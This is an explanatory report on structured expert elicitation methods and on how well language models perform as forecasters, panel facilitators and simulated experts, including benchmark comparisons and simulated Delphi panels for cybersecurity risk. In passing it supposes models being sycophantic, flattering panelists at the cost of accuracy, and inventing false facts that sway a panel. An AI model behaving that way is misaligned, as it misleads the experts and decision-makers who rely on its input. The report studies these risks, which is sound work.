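# Language models as facilitators and panelists in structured expert judgment

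## What is structured expert judgment, and who does what in it?

Structured expert judgment is a family of documented procedures for getting numerical estimates from a panel of experts and combining them into one answer. Many authors call it structured expert elicitation, and some reserve the term "structured expert judgment" for one of these procedures, Cooke's classical model. The panelists, usually five to a dozen people, give the estimates. A facilitator runs the procedure and the discussion without giving estimates. Rules set in advance cover the wording of the questions, when panelists may see one another's answers, and how the answers are combined. Ordinary meetings leave all of this open, and they often go wrong because senior people dominate, early speakers set the direction, and members who doubt the emerging view keep their doubts to themselves.

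Researchers are now trying language models in three roles on these panels: facilitator, devil's advocate (a participant assigned to argue against the view the group is forming) and simulated expert. The standard for all three is how well people do with the same procedures.

### When a decision needs experts' numbers

In the 2000s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted to revise its rules on the size of pipe break that a reactor's design must allow for, so it needed to know how often leaks of each size occur in the cooling system. Large breaks are far too rare to estimate their frequency by counting them. In *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*, Tregoning, Abramson and Scott (2008) therefore obtained estimates from experts, separately for the two main types of American reactor.

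The Commission's earlier reactor safety study, from 1975, was the first attempt to standardize the use of expert judgment, according to *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018). The study documented how its experts arrived at their numbers, opened the process to scientific review, and revealed large differences between the experts. Since then, the field's central problem has been deciding which experts to believe and how to combine their judgments when they disagree.

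Only some gaps in the data call for a panel. Colson and Cooke rule out quantities that someone can measure, such as the speed of light, and questions on which no field has relevant expertise, such as the behavior of a god. A panel is also unnecessary when there is a long record of past data and an agreed way of extrapolating from it. Colson and Cooke's ideal case is the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which an experiment could measure in theory but not in practice. The procedures deal only with facts, so a panel of metallurgists cannot settle how much risk of a pipe break the public should bear, which is a question of values.

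### Ranges, calibration and the Brier score

A single estimate, such as 40, doesn't show how sure an expert is, so experts in Cooke's model give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each quantity. An expert thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the true value is below the first number, a 50 percent chance that it is below the second, and a 95 percent chance that it is below the third. She therefore thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it lies between the first and third.

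Calibration is how closely an expert's stated probabilities or ranges match how often they prove right. Someone who gives 90 percent ranges for ten quantities should expect about one true value to fall outside. A perfectly calibrated expert would have three or more misses about 7 percent of the time and five or more only 0.2 percent of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for five misses. Organizers check calibration with seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon know but the panelists don't. Ranges also need to be narrow enough to be useful. A panelist who estimates that between 3 and 90 percent of a population is exposed to some hazard will rarely be wrong, but a range of 5 to 10 percent is far more useful if it proves right.

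Forecasters mostly use the Brier score for events that either happen or don't. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over questions. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 0.5 to every question gets 0.25.

### Four procedures

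The Delphi method, the oldest of the four, dates from early Cold War work on forecasting technology. In its traditional form, panelists never meet and don't know each other's identities. Each submits an estimate with written reasons, the facilitator circulates the answers without names, and each panelist then revises or keeps their estimate. This typically takes two or three rounds. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues, in their chapter of Sutherland's *Transforming Conservation* (2022), say the aim is to converge, with the mean or median of the last round becoming the group's answer. The balance between agreement and calculation varies. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, report definitions of consensus ranging from 51 to 80 percent agreement. They also describe a European Food Safety Authority version that doesn't seek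 consensus but instead fixes the number of rounds and averages the estimates.

IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps Delphi's private estimates and adds a discussion among the panelists. It grew out of the Australian government's requests for better decisions on biosecurity. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the steps. Panelists first investigate the question, consulting anyone except one another, and give a private estimate. The facilitator then shows everyone a chart of all the estimates under codenames, and the panel discusses them in a room, by teleconference or by email. The discussion is meant to clarify the question and test reasons and evidence, and explicitly not to reach agreement. Panelists then make a second private estimate, and an analyst averages these, usually with equal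 weights.

In the Sheffield framework, SHELF, each expert first gives an individual judgment, one to one with a facilitator. The group then meets, preferably face to face, to discuss their differences and agree on one probability distribution, which states how likely each possible value is. Where the experts still differ, the facilitator asks how a rational, impartial observer would sum up the group's views. One study used this process for a cell therapy for multiple myeloma. Clinicians looked at survival curves from a short study, individually estimated longer-term survival, then saw the anonymous estimates and agreed on a joint one. Soares and colleagues warn that the joint distribution may be too narrow, since striving for agreement can reduce the visible differences between experts.

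In Cooke's classical model, panelists individually give 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates for the target quantities and for a set of seed questions from their own field. They don't need to discuss their answers. An analyst scores each panelist on the seed questions, then combines the target estimates by arithmetic, giving more weight to panelists with better scores and often none to those with poor scores.

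Colson and Cooke illustrate the model with a study of the Great Lakes. Nine experts estimated what the levels of fishing and other services from the lakes would be if ships had never brought invasive species in through the St. Lawrence Seaway. Thirteen seed questions covered quantities such as fish landings and anglers' spending in 2006, for which official figures had not yet been published. Only two of the nine experts received any weight. The central estimates hardly differed from those of an equal-weight average, but the equal-weight ranges were 34 percent wider.

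### One quantity through two IDEA rounds

In this invented example, a water utility asks five panelists how many of its 1,000 pumps will fail next year. For quantities, panelists using IDEA give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the bounds. Birch gives a range of 30 to 60 pumps, a best guess of 40, and a confidence of 50 percent. The others all happen to choose 80 percent confidence, so the analyst widens Birch's range to match, multiplying each bound's distance from the best guess by 80/50. The lower bound drops from 30 to 24, and the upper bound rises from 60 to 72.

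| Panelist | Round 1: best guess (80% range) | Round 2: best guess (80% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 30 (20–50) | 35 (22–55) |
| Birch | 40 (24–72) | 40 (24–72) |
| Cedar | 35 (25–45) | 35 (25–45) |
| Dogwood | 200 (150–300) | 50 (35–80) |
| Elm | 25 (15–40) | 30 (20–50) |
| Group mean | 66 (47–101) | 38 (25–60) |

Nobody on the panel believes the first-round mean of 66. The facilitator asks the whole group what could push the figure as high as 200. Dogwood had counted every unplanned stop, including those that a restart resolves, while the others had counted only pumps that need replacing. The facilitator clarifies what to count. But Dogwood also knows that a batch of 60 pumps is past its rated life. Ash and Elm did not know this and raise their estimates a little, while Birch and Cedar keep theirs.

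The median of the first-round estimates would have been 35 without any discussion. Using it would have removed the effect of the misreading, but no one would have brought up the aging pumps.

Hemming and colleagues describe a similar case from a real panel, which estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the panelists put it at 0.5 or lower, and the remaining estimate raised the first-round mean to 10.16. After the discussion, three panelists changed their estimates and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14.

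### What the facilitator does

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) distinguish the analyst, who designs the elicitation and works out the results, from the facilitator, who manages the experts. One person often does both jobs, ideally someone with no stake in the outcome.

The work starts with wording the questions. "Very unlikely" can mean 10 percent to one panelist and 30 percent to another, so a usable question asks for a number and specifies the place, period and unit. Hemming and colleagues recommend that at least two subject specialists check the draft questions.

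Preparing the evidence is tricky because any number in a briefing can act as an anchor, pulling panelists' estimates toward it. In the classic demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel before asking people what share of United Nations members are African countries. People who saw it stop at 10 guessed 25 percent on average, while those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45 percent. Soares and colleagues include a dossier of existing evidence in the normal preparation for an elicitation, but Hemming and colleagues prefer to withhold background data until after the first round, so that panelists start from their own reasoning and sources.

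When people give ranges that they are 90 percent confident in, the ranges typically contain the true value half the time or less, according to research that Wintle and colleagues review in Sutherland's book. It helps to ask panelists for the low and high ends before the best guess, because a best guess given first anchors the range. It also helps to let them choose their own level of confidence. The facilitator or analyst also catches simple mistakes, such as an answer in tonnes where the question asked for kilograms, or a lower bound above the upper one.

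Between rounds, the facilitator shares the panelists' estimates and reasons with the group, without names. During the discussion, the facilitator picks out contrasting estimates, asks what would have to be true for each, and keeps two or three people from dominating. Junior members often hold back when they disagree with senior ones, even though the junior members are often more accurate. Groups also dwell on what everybody already knows. Psychologists study this habit with hidden profile tasks, in which members can find the best option only by pooling facts they hold separately.

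It is unclear how much skill a facilitator needs. According to the SHELF website, an untrained facilitator who follows the documentation carefully should be able to run a competent elicitation, but Soares and colleagues say that SHELF's consensus discussion requires an experienced one. A language model with the documentation in its instructions is a plausible facilitator if following the documentation is enough, but a weaker candidate if the skill lies in noticing how the experts are reacting.

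### What the devil's advocate is for

A panel can agree too early. People take the first few opinions they hear as evidence and discount their own, or they keep a contrary view to themselves to protect their reputation. To counter this, one member acts as devil's advocate and attacks the prevailing view, whatever he or she privately thinks of it. The devil's advocate need not offer an alternative.

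Wintle and colleagues cite Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of five studies. In those studies, devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation, by between 0.13 and 0.64 standard deviations. An alternative technique, in which two sides build opposed plans and debate them, showed a gain of 0.16 standard deviations that could easily be zero. This is modest support for devil's advocacy, and Wintle and colleagues suggest only that it could also be useful for groups of experts.

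None of the four procedures assigns anyone the role of devil's advocate. In IDEA, the facilitator instead presses every panelist to consider the opposite. This technique has some support from a 1980 experiment, in which people became better calibrated when they had to give reasons against their own answers.

### A language model in each role

To use a language model as facilitator, the organizers write a prompt (the instructions and material the model works from) containing the rules of the procedure, the question, and the panel's anonymous estimates and reasons. They instruct the model to summarize, ask about gaps and contrasts, and keep any estimate of its own out of the conversation. For a devil's advocate, the prompt contains the view the group is leaning toward, the reasons for it, and an instruction to argue against them. For a simulated expert, it contains a persona (a description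 of background and outlook, such as "a hydrologist with twenty years in flood control"), the question, and the answer format, such as 5/50/95. One base model (the underlying system, such as a version of GPT or Claude) can run any number of personas, so the organizers can assemble a whole panel of simulated experts in minutes.

Three concerns recur. A number in a model's output may anchor the panelists, pulling their later estimates toward it. A model may be sycophantic, sacrificing accuracy to agree with panelists or praise what they say. If many panelists consult the same model, or one model plays many personas, the judgments may homogenize, losing the variety that makes a panel useful.

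### How well human panels perform

Individual experts are poor at stating their own uncertainty. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional studies in which 320 experts answered seed questions from their own fields. Only 87 passed a calibration test at the usual 5 percent level. About a third did so badly that a well-calibrated expert would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a result. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the collection to 49 studies and 530 experts, about three-quarters of whom failed.

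Experts' credentials and standing among colleagues don't predict who will pass, but luck alone doesn't explain the differences between experts. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, a thousand times per study. The real panel's average calibration score beat 95 percent of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, when luck alone would produce that result in only two or three.

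Groups do better than their typical member. In one test of IDEA that Wintle and colleagues report, six of eight groups, each with five to nine members, were more accurate in the second round than three-quarters of the individuals. Pooling all 58 participants gave no better a result than the average group, which matters now that software can add panelists at almost no cost. In an experiment with 227 people, Delphi groups were more accurate than groups that simply met and talked. In a forecasting tournament funded by the US government, the organizers put the top 2 percent of first-year performers, the superforecasters, into teams, and these beat all the other teams by a wide margin two years in a row.

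A study of 211 teams and 969 face-to-face discussions found that interaction improved accuracy only where the more accurate members were already the more confident ones. Elsewhere, confident members presumably swayed the group without knowing more than the others.

How experts' answers are weighted also affects the result. Cooke and colleagues weighted experts by their performance on some of the seed questions, then used the remaining seed questions to compare those weights with equal weights. On a score that combines calibration with narrowness of range, performance weights did better in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges; on calibration alone, equal weights did slightly better. Cooke invented the model being tested, but he has put all the data online for others to check.

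A plain average of everyone's middle estimates did worst. Its typical error was 1.46 times that of averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and then taking the middle of the result, and 1.65 times that of the best performance-weighted version. Averaging the ends of ranges is also risky. If one expert says 0 to 1 and another says 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which neither believes. IDEA normally averages this way. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge the evidence against the method but keep it because it is quick and panelists understand it.

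There is much less evidence for SHELF. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compared it with Cooke's model and with equal weights in one elicitation for a clinical trial. The group's agreed judgment was better than any of the initial individual ones, but the panel had only three members. As of 2021, Hanea and colleagues knew of no well-powered experiment that compared the main procedures, and of no study that measured the facilitator's effect on an elicitation panel. There was therefore no human score to compare with that of a model that facilitates, whereas a model that gives estimates can answer the same seed questions as the other panelists.

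## How accurate and well calibrated are language models as forecasters?

At the end of 2026, the best automated forecasters are about as accurate as the best human ones on questions that resolve within a few months. The evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, where every question serves as a seed question whose answer nobody knows yet. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), makes the slightly stronger claim that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions.

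Many of the people debating how well language models forecast have a commercial interest in the answer. Good Judgment, the most persistent critic of claims about their accuracy, sells forecasts by human superforecasters. Startups such as Mantic and Preseen, whose bots rank near the top of the leaderboards, sell machine forecasts. Metaculus, the platform behind the cleanest comparison, lists its professional forecasters among its services.

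### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus has run forecasting tournaments for bots since 2024, now under the name FutureEval. Each bot is a program that fetches a question, searches for news, calls one or more language models and submits a forecast. Developers compete for $175,000 in prizes a year, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026).

In Spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter. Ten Metaculus Pro Forecasters, whom the platform picks for their track record and clear explanations of their reasoning, also received a random third of the questions. The pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see what the pros had said.

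Metaculus ranks the bots on questions that the pros were not given, and the top ten become the bot team. It then compares the bot team with the pro team on the questions both were given, so a bot can't make the team by being lucky on the questions used for the comparison. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the pro team gave to the actual outcome. If the bots gave it 50 percent and the pros gave it 60 percent, the bots score about −18. Zero means a tie, and a positive average would mean that the bots had won.

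| Season | Bot team's average score | Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In Q2 2025 the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 percent lower than the pros did. By Summer 2026 the shortfall was about 0.25 percent. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for that gap, so two equally good teams would usually finish further apart by luck alone. The pros have finished ahead in all six comparisons, but the last two provide almost no evidence about who is better. For Spring, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so a modest lead for either side fits the data.

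The bots' big improvement came between Q2 2025 and Spring 2026. There was no clear trend over the first four seasons, and anyone extrapolating from them would have expected the bots to stay well behind.

The Spring result, which Wilson (2026) published in September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, also varied more across questions than its average suggests. The pros did better on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numeric questions (3.47) and behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice ones (−5.02). This pattern would be interesting for expert panels, which mostly work with numbers, but there were fewer than 30 numeric questions and only nine multiple-choice ones.

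The individual rankings are more favorable to the pros. In Spring, nine of the ten pros beat every bot. In Summer, four did, and pros took six of the top ten places. These rankings probably overstate the pros' advantage somewhat, because each pro could see what the other nine thought before finalizing a forecast, while the bots did not see one another's forecasts.

Adding bots to a team improves its forecasts only up to a point. In Spring the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the pro team, and teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, though the decline leveled off at around 50 bots. In Summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about as badly as the ten-bot team of 2024. An organizer who puts every available model on a panel could therefore lose the accuracy gained since 2024.

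Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal public contest of about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the top two places in Spring 2026 and Preseen's bot came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot was leading the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans. Luck can affect the rankings a lot with only about fifty questions, so the FutureEval comparison deserves more weight than any one Cup.

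### What an ordinary model can do

Someone setting up an expert panel is more likely to use an ordinary model with a good prompt than a prizewinning bot. Metaculus also tests this setup, and in Spring it ran 65 simple bots of its own, nearly all with the same prompt of about 30 lines. A typical bot searches for news, runs the prompt five times and combines the answers.

The best of Metaculus's own bots used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and came 18th of 173. A similarly simple bot had come second of 96 in Q2 2025, so the software that developers build around the models now seems to matter more. Newer models could also explain the drop, because Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged all season while other developers could switch, and nine of the ten best-placed developers who answered its survey were using GPT-5.4.

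Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did, and the bot that reasoned more scored higher in every pair. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 at the high reasoning setting and 4.56 at the standard one, on a scale where zero is the average of the competing bots. The choice of search provider made no clear difference.

An ordinary model forecasts far better than the casual human participant and slightly worse than the typical committed one. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus synthesis from May, reports that one of the platform's simple bots ranked 33rd of 1,130 participants in the Spring 2026 Cup, and 33rd of the 54 who forecast more than three-quarters of the questions. The bot ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several newer models have since overtaken. Alexander puts ordinary models about six months behind the specialized bots and expects them to match top humans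 by the end of the year.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The other main source of evidence is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics or records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus and tend to concern one-off events.

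*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of every model. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) estimated the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 and projected that it would disappear in November 2026, give or take a year. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

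The top system, from the company Cassi, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, the first identified system to do so. Models had already caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, a preliminary table covering only those questions ranked 17 entries above the superforecasters.

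"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The p-value for a difference was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries, so the latter could easily be a little worse than the superforecasters. The comparison also rests on few human forecasts, and only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered have resolved. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with a machine win.

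The superforecasters and today's models also answered different questions, because the superforecasters gave their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the models have worked on later rounds. To compare them, the institute adjusts for how hard each question was. For market questions, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. If the market's probability was 0.7, the forecaster's was 0.8 and the event happened, the forecaster scores 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means that the forecaster beat the market. The superforecasters average −0.0173.

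### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment replied within days in *Not So Fast*, objecting mainly that models which improve every few months are being compared with a human score fixed in 2024. The institute concedes that its extrapolation gets less reliable with time, and it announced a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. No results from that round seem to be out yet.

FutureEval avoids this problem by bringing in the pros anew for each comparison. Good Judgment made the same point, noting with approval that the pros had been beating the models "by a large margin". That fairly described the results published by July, but the margin was no longer large in the Spring scores, which came out in September.

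Another complaint is that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and barely updated their forecasts, while discussion and updating are a large part of how they normally work. This is a serious objection because teams of superforecasters far outperformed other teams in the US government's tournament. A reader's comment under *How well can large language models predict the future* objects that the benchmark is instead unfair to the models, because it compares a single model with the median of a crowd. Both objections are right, since taking a median cancels out individual errors but doesn't let forecasters learn from each other. FutureEval's pros can talk to one another, and the bots have still drawn level with them, but FutureEval doesn't test updating over weeks or months.

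In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters argue that because new AI systems enter every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. This concern matters less when several entries from different companies reach the same level together, as they did in July.

### Are the models copying the market?

The most damaging objection is that a model can score well on market questions by repeating what human traders already think. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

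In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, used 423,396 resolved forecasts to measure how much information the forecasters add to the market price, and published the code. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. The test is slightly harsh because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which is more accurate than the older price the forecasters saw. But on the public leaderboard, three-quarters of the entries scored no better than they would have by submitting the older price unchanged.

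At the other end, Cassi's system and the superforecasters stand out, with average errors 0.0220 and 0.0173 lower than the market's. Among 527 entries, a couple would look this good by luck, and after correcting for that, Dominus finds no entry that demonstrably beats the market. But the argument in July was already about these two, so nobody picked them out for their scores in this test, and taken on their own, both results are statistically significant.

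The superforecasters also saw market prices, and one wrote that the current price of 36 percent was "about right". So the objection that models copy market prices doesn't show that the humans judged more independently. Cassi uses the market price explicitly. When its forecast differs a lot from the price, a model reviews the forecast and may change it. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improves the Brier score by nearly 0.01.

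Performance without a market price matters more for expert panels, since there is no betting market on how often reactor pipes break. The institute runs its own basic models, which cannot look things up and lack the other tools that entrants use, on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus gives the results on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 50. With the price, these models typically scored 68.1, while copying it exactly would have scored 70.9. Without it, they scored 51.5, barely better than always answering 50 percent. Searching the web helps, but a search may also turn up a market price, so even the FutureEval scores may partly reflect human traders' forecasts.

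Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI did as well as the market and, according to its written reasoning, relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, at which the Fed cut rates, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 percent, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90 for a time. The sample is small because the Fed makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, and the test was a backtest, which can leak answers to a model even with precautions.

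Other evidence also suggests that good human forecasters can improve on a market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for its forecasters on 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket. The Alaska race was still undecided, but the superforecasters would have stayed ahead whoever won. These are the company's own figures, and forecast errors for races held on the same night tend to run in the same direction, so the 16 races provide less evidence than 16 independent tests would. The comparison did not include an AI system.

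### Do the stated probabilities mean what they say?

A panel needs models to be both accurate and well calibrated. Tournament scores only partly show whether they are, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still provide almost no information. About a third of the yes-or-no questions in the Spring FutureEval tournament resolved yes. A forecaster who answered 33 percent every time would have been well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.22, but that is only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent.

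The scores put some limit on how overconfident the bots could have been, because FutureEval's logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the bot team had given 1 percent to something that happened and the pros had given it 20 percent, that one question would have lowered the bots' total by about 300 points, or their average over the 99 shared questions by about 3. The bot team finished at −1.25, so it can't have made many such mistakes without equally large gains to offset them. However, this result is for the median of ten selected bots, many of which already average several runs or models. It is much weaker evidence about a single answer from a single model.

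There is less direct evidence on calibration. Cassi told Bastani and colleagues that it does not correct its forecasts for calibration afterwards because it finds that current models, in this case OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, are already broadly well calibrated. Cassi has published no figures to support this, although it has the best record of any developer on ForecastBench. The developers who answered Metaculus's Spring survey disagreed about whether adjusting a model's probabilities afterwards helps, and some recommended specific steps against overconfidence.

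The prompt also affects how confident a model sounds. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly, and it has them describe one scenario for each outcome before giving a number. The same model may give a more confident answer without these instructions.

ForecastBench's market questions are not ideal for testing calibration either. Half of them have a market price within five percentage points of 0 or 100, so they are nearly settled when the forecasters see them. A model can look well calibrated on such questions by following the price, yet be unreliable when the true probability is closer to 30 or 60 percent. The institute plans to add quantile questions, which ask for ranges like those Cooke's panelists give. These would be much closer to what expert panels need. There are also separate tests of the ranges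 that simulated experts give.

A well-calibrated model can still give a panel false facts. In the water utility example, two other people changed their estimates because of what Dogwood knew about the aging pumps. A model that invented a batch of aging pumps could sway them just as easily.

### The questions that panels face

Nearly everything above concerns unconditional questions that resolve within months. Expert panels often face other kinds of questions, such as how many of a water utility's pumps will fail if it replaces the aging batch, and how many will fail if it doesn't.

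Alexander spoke with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, which tested models on conditional questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The models seemed to misunderstand what was being asked. Alexander's contacts expected gradual improvement and thought that models were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but would not say how the models compare with an average smart person. A new benchmark should give a better measure in a few months.

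Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker who needs to know the effect of a choice with everything else held the same. Suppose a forecaster says that a weak economy in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win in 2026. That may be only because a weak economy in 2026 would both help the Democrats win and continue into 2027, in which case their victory would not harm the economy.

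One approach is to have a model forecast every combination of the other factors that matter. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel, but a model can forecast them all at a higher cost. At least one company does something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works. Such studies are hard to do because researchers can't rerun history with one factor changed. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. This should show whether models can tell causes from coincidences in the game, though the skill may not carry over to pumps or elections.

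There is far less evidence on long-range questions, for models and humans alike. Good Judgment points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far tend to have short horizons and plentiful data. Some of its superforecasters expect models to struggle where data are sparse and context matters more. Many of the problems given to expert panels are of this kind. The prediction is plausible, but the tournaments haven't tested it properly.

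Forecasts of AI progress are a reason for caution about relying on a general forecasting record. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, while AI experts did better. Alexander says top AI forecasting systems have made the same mistake as human forecasters. Last summer they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, in 2026. In this field at least, subject knowledge was worth more than general forecasting skill, which is an argument for keeping subject experts on the panel.

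A direct comparison between experts and bots is under way in political science. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents the median forecasts from its expert survey alongside those of Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. The expert forecasts cover only six main events, so the result will be suggestive at most, even after all six have resolved.

Some questions will never resolve. If a panel estimates that a large pipe breaks once in 100,000 years of reactor operation, no tournament can score that estimate, whether it comes from a person or a model. Organizers can only test panelists on seed questions from the same field and assume that the skill carries over. When the panelist is a model, the answers to the seed questions may also be in its training data. Using official figures that have not yet been published, as in the Great Lakes study, would avoid this problem.

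## Can simulated experts stand in for real ones?

Simulated experts tend to agree with human experts when the answer is close to a number in the briefing. When it is further away, their estimates can differ from the human panel's by a factor of two or more, and estimates from two models simulating the same experts can differ by even more. Nearly all the evidence comes from cybersecurity, and much of it measures agreement with experts, which is a weaker standard than accuracy.

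Cybersecurity researchers turned to simulated experts because they need more estimates than people can supply. The European Union's code of practice for AI calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. It doesn't define these methods, and there is no consensus on what they are, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). One approach is to break an attack into steps and ask experts for an estimate at each step, for several kinds of attack and several levels of AI capability. This adds up to thousands of estimates, and a single three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months.

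### A Delphi panel without people

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaces every panelist and the facilitator with a language model. Its cybersecurity panels have five personas: a defensive security specialist, a malware reverse engineer, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The defensive specialist has ten years of experience in a security operations center and looks for points where a defender could detect an attack.

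Each simulated expert receives a persona, the question and the evidence, and returns a best estimate, a plausible range and a written rationale. Another instance of the model, the mediator, then summarizes the spread of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without recommending a value. The remaining steps are the same as in any Delphi study.

Repeating a ransomware study with GPT-5.1 in place of the human participants cost about $11 and took 11 minutes. Organizers can therefore rerun the same simulated panel with one piece of evidence removed, the question reworded or the base model swapped. Human panelists would remember the first briefing, which could influence their answers the second time.

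### Predicting a missing score

The most informative test uses questions with known answers. Cybersecurity benchmarks are standard sets of tasks, such as exploiting or repairing flawed software, with published success rates for various AI agents. Lorenz and Fritz hid one score at a time, showed the simulated experts the remaining scores with a description of each agent, and had them estimate the missing one. They did this for 20 agents on Cybench and 23 on CyberGym. On BountyBench, where each of ten agents has separate scores for detecting, exploiting and patching flaws, they did it for all 30 scores.

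The two leading models in the test were GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken. Their panels' estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the visible scores would have given errors of 12 to 20 points. Two models with downloadable weights, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as the leading pair.

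The correlation on BountyBench is less impressive than it looks, because agents patch far more flaws than they detect. Guessing the average score for each kind of task is enough to get a correlation of 0.79. Within a single kind of task, the panels' correlation was 0.71.

Lorenz and Fritz then replaced the names of the agents and benchmarks with placeholders and left only the numbers. The correlation fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Guessing tends to produce negative correlations here because, without other information, the natural guess is near the average of the visible scores, and hiding a high score lowers that average. Restoring the agents' names brought back most of the accuracy, while describing the benchmark made almost no difference. When the list was anonymous, one simulated expert had simply continued the spacing of the numbers. With the names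 restored, it placed GPT-4o between a model it considered stronger and one it considered weaker.

The simulated experts might have remembered the published scores, so Lorenz and Fritz asked each model for the Cybench scores without showing it any other scores. The average errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 in the main test. For agents whose results came out after the models' training data ended, the errors in the main test rose only to 5.3 and 6.7, and that increase could be due to chance. Memorized scores therefore explain little of the models' accuracy in the main test.

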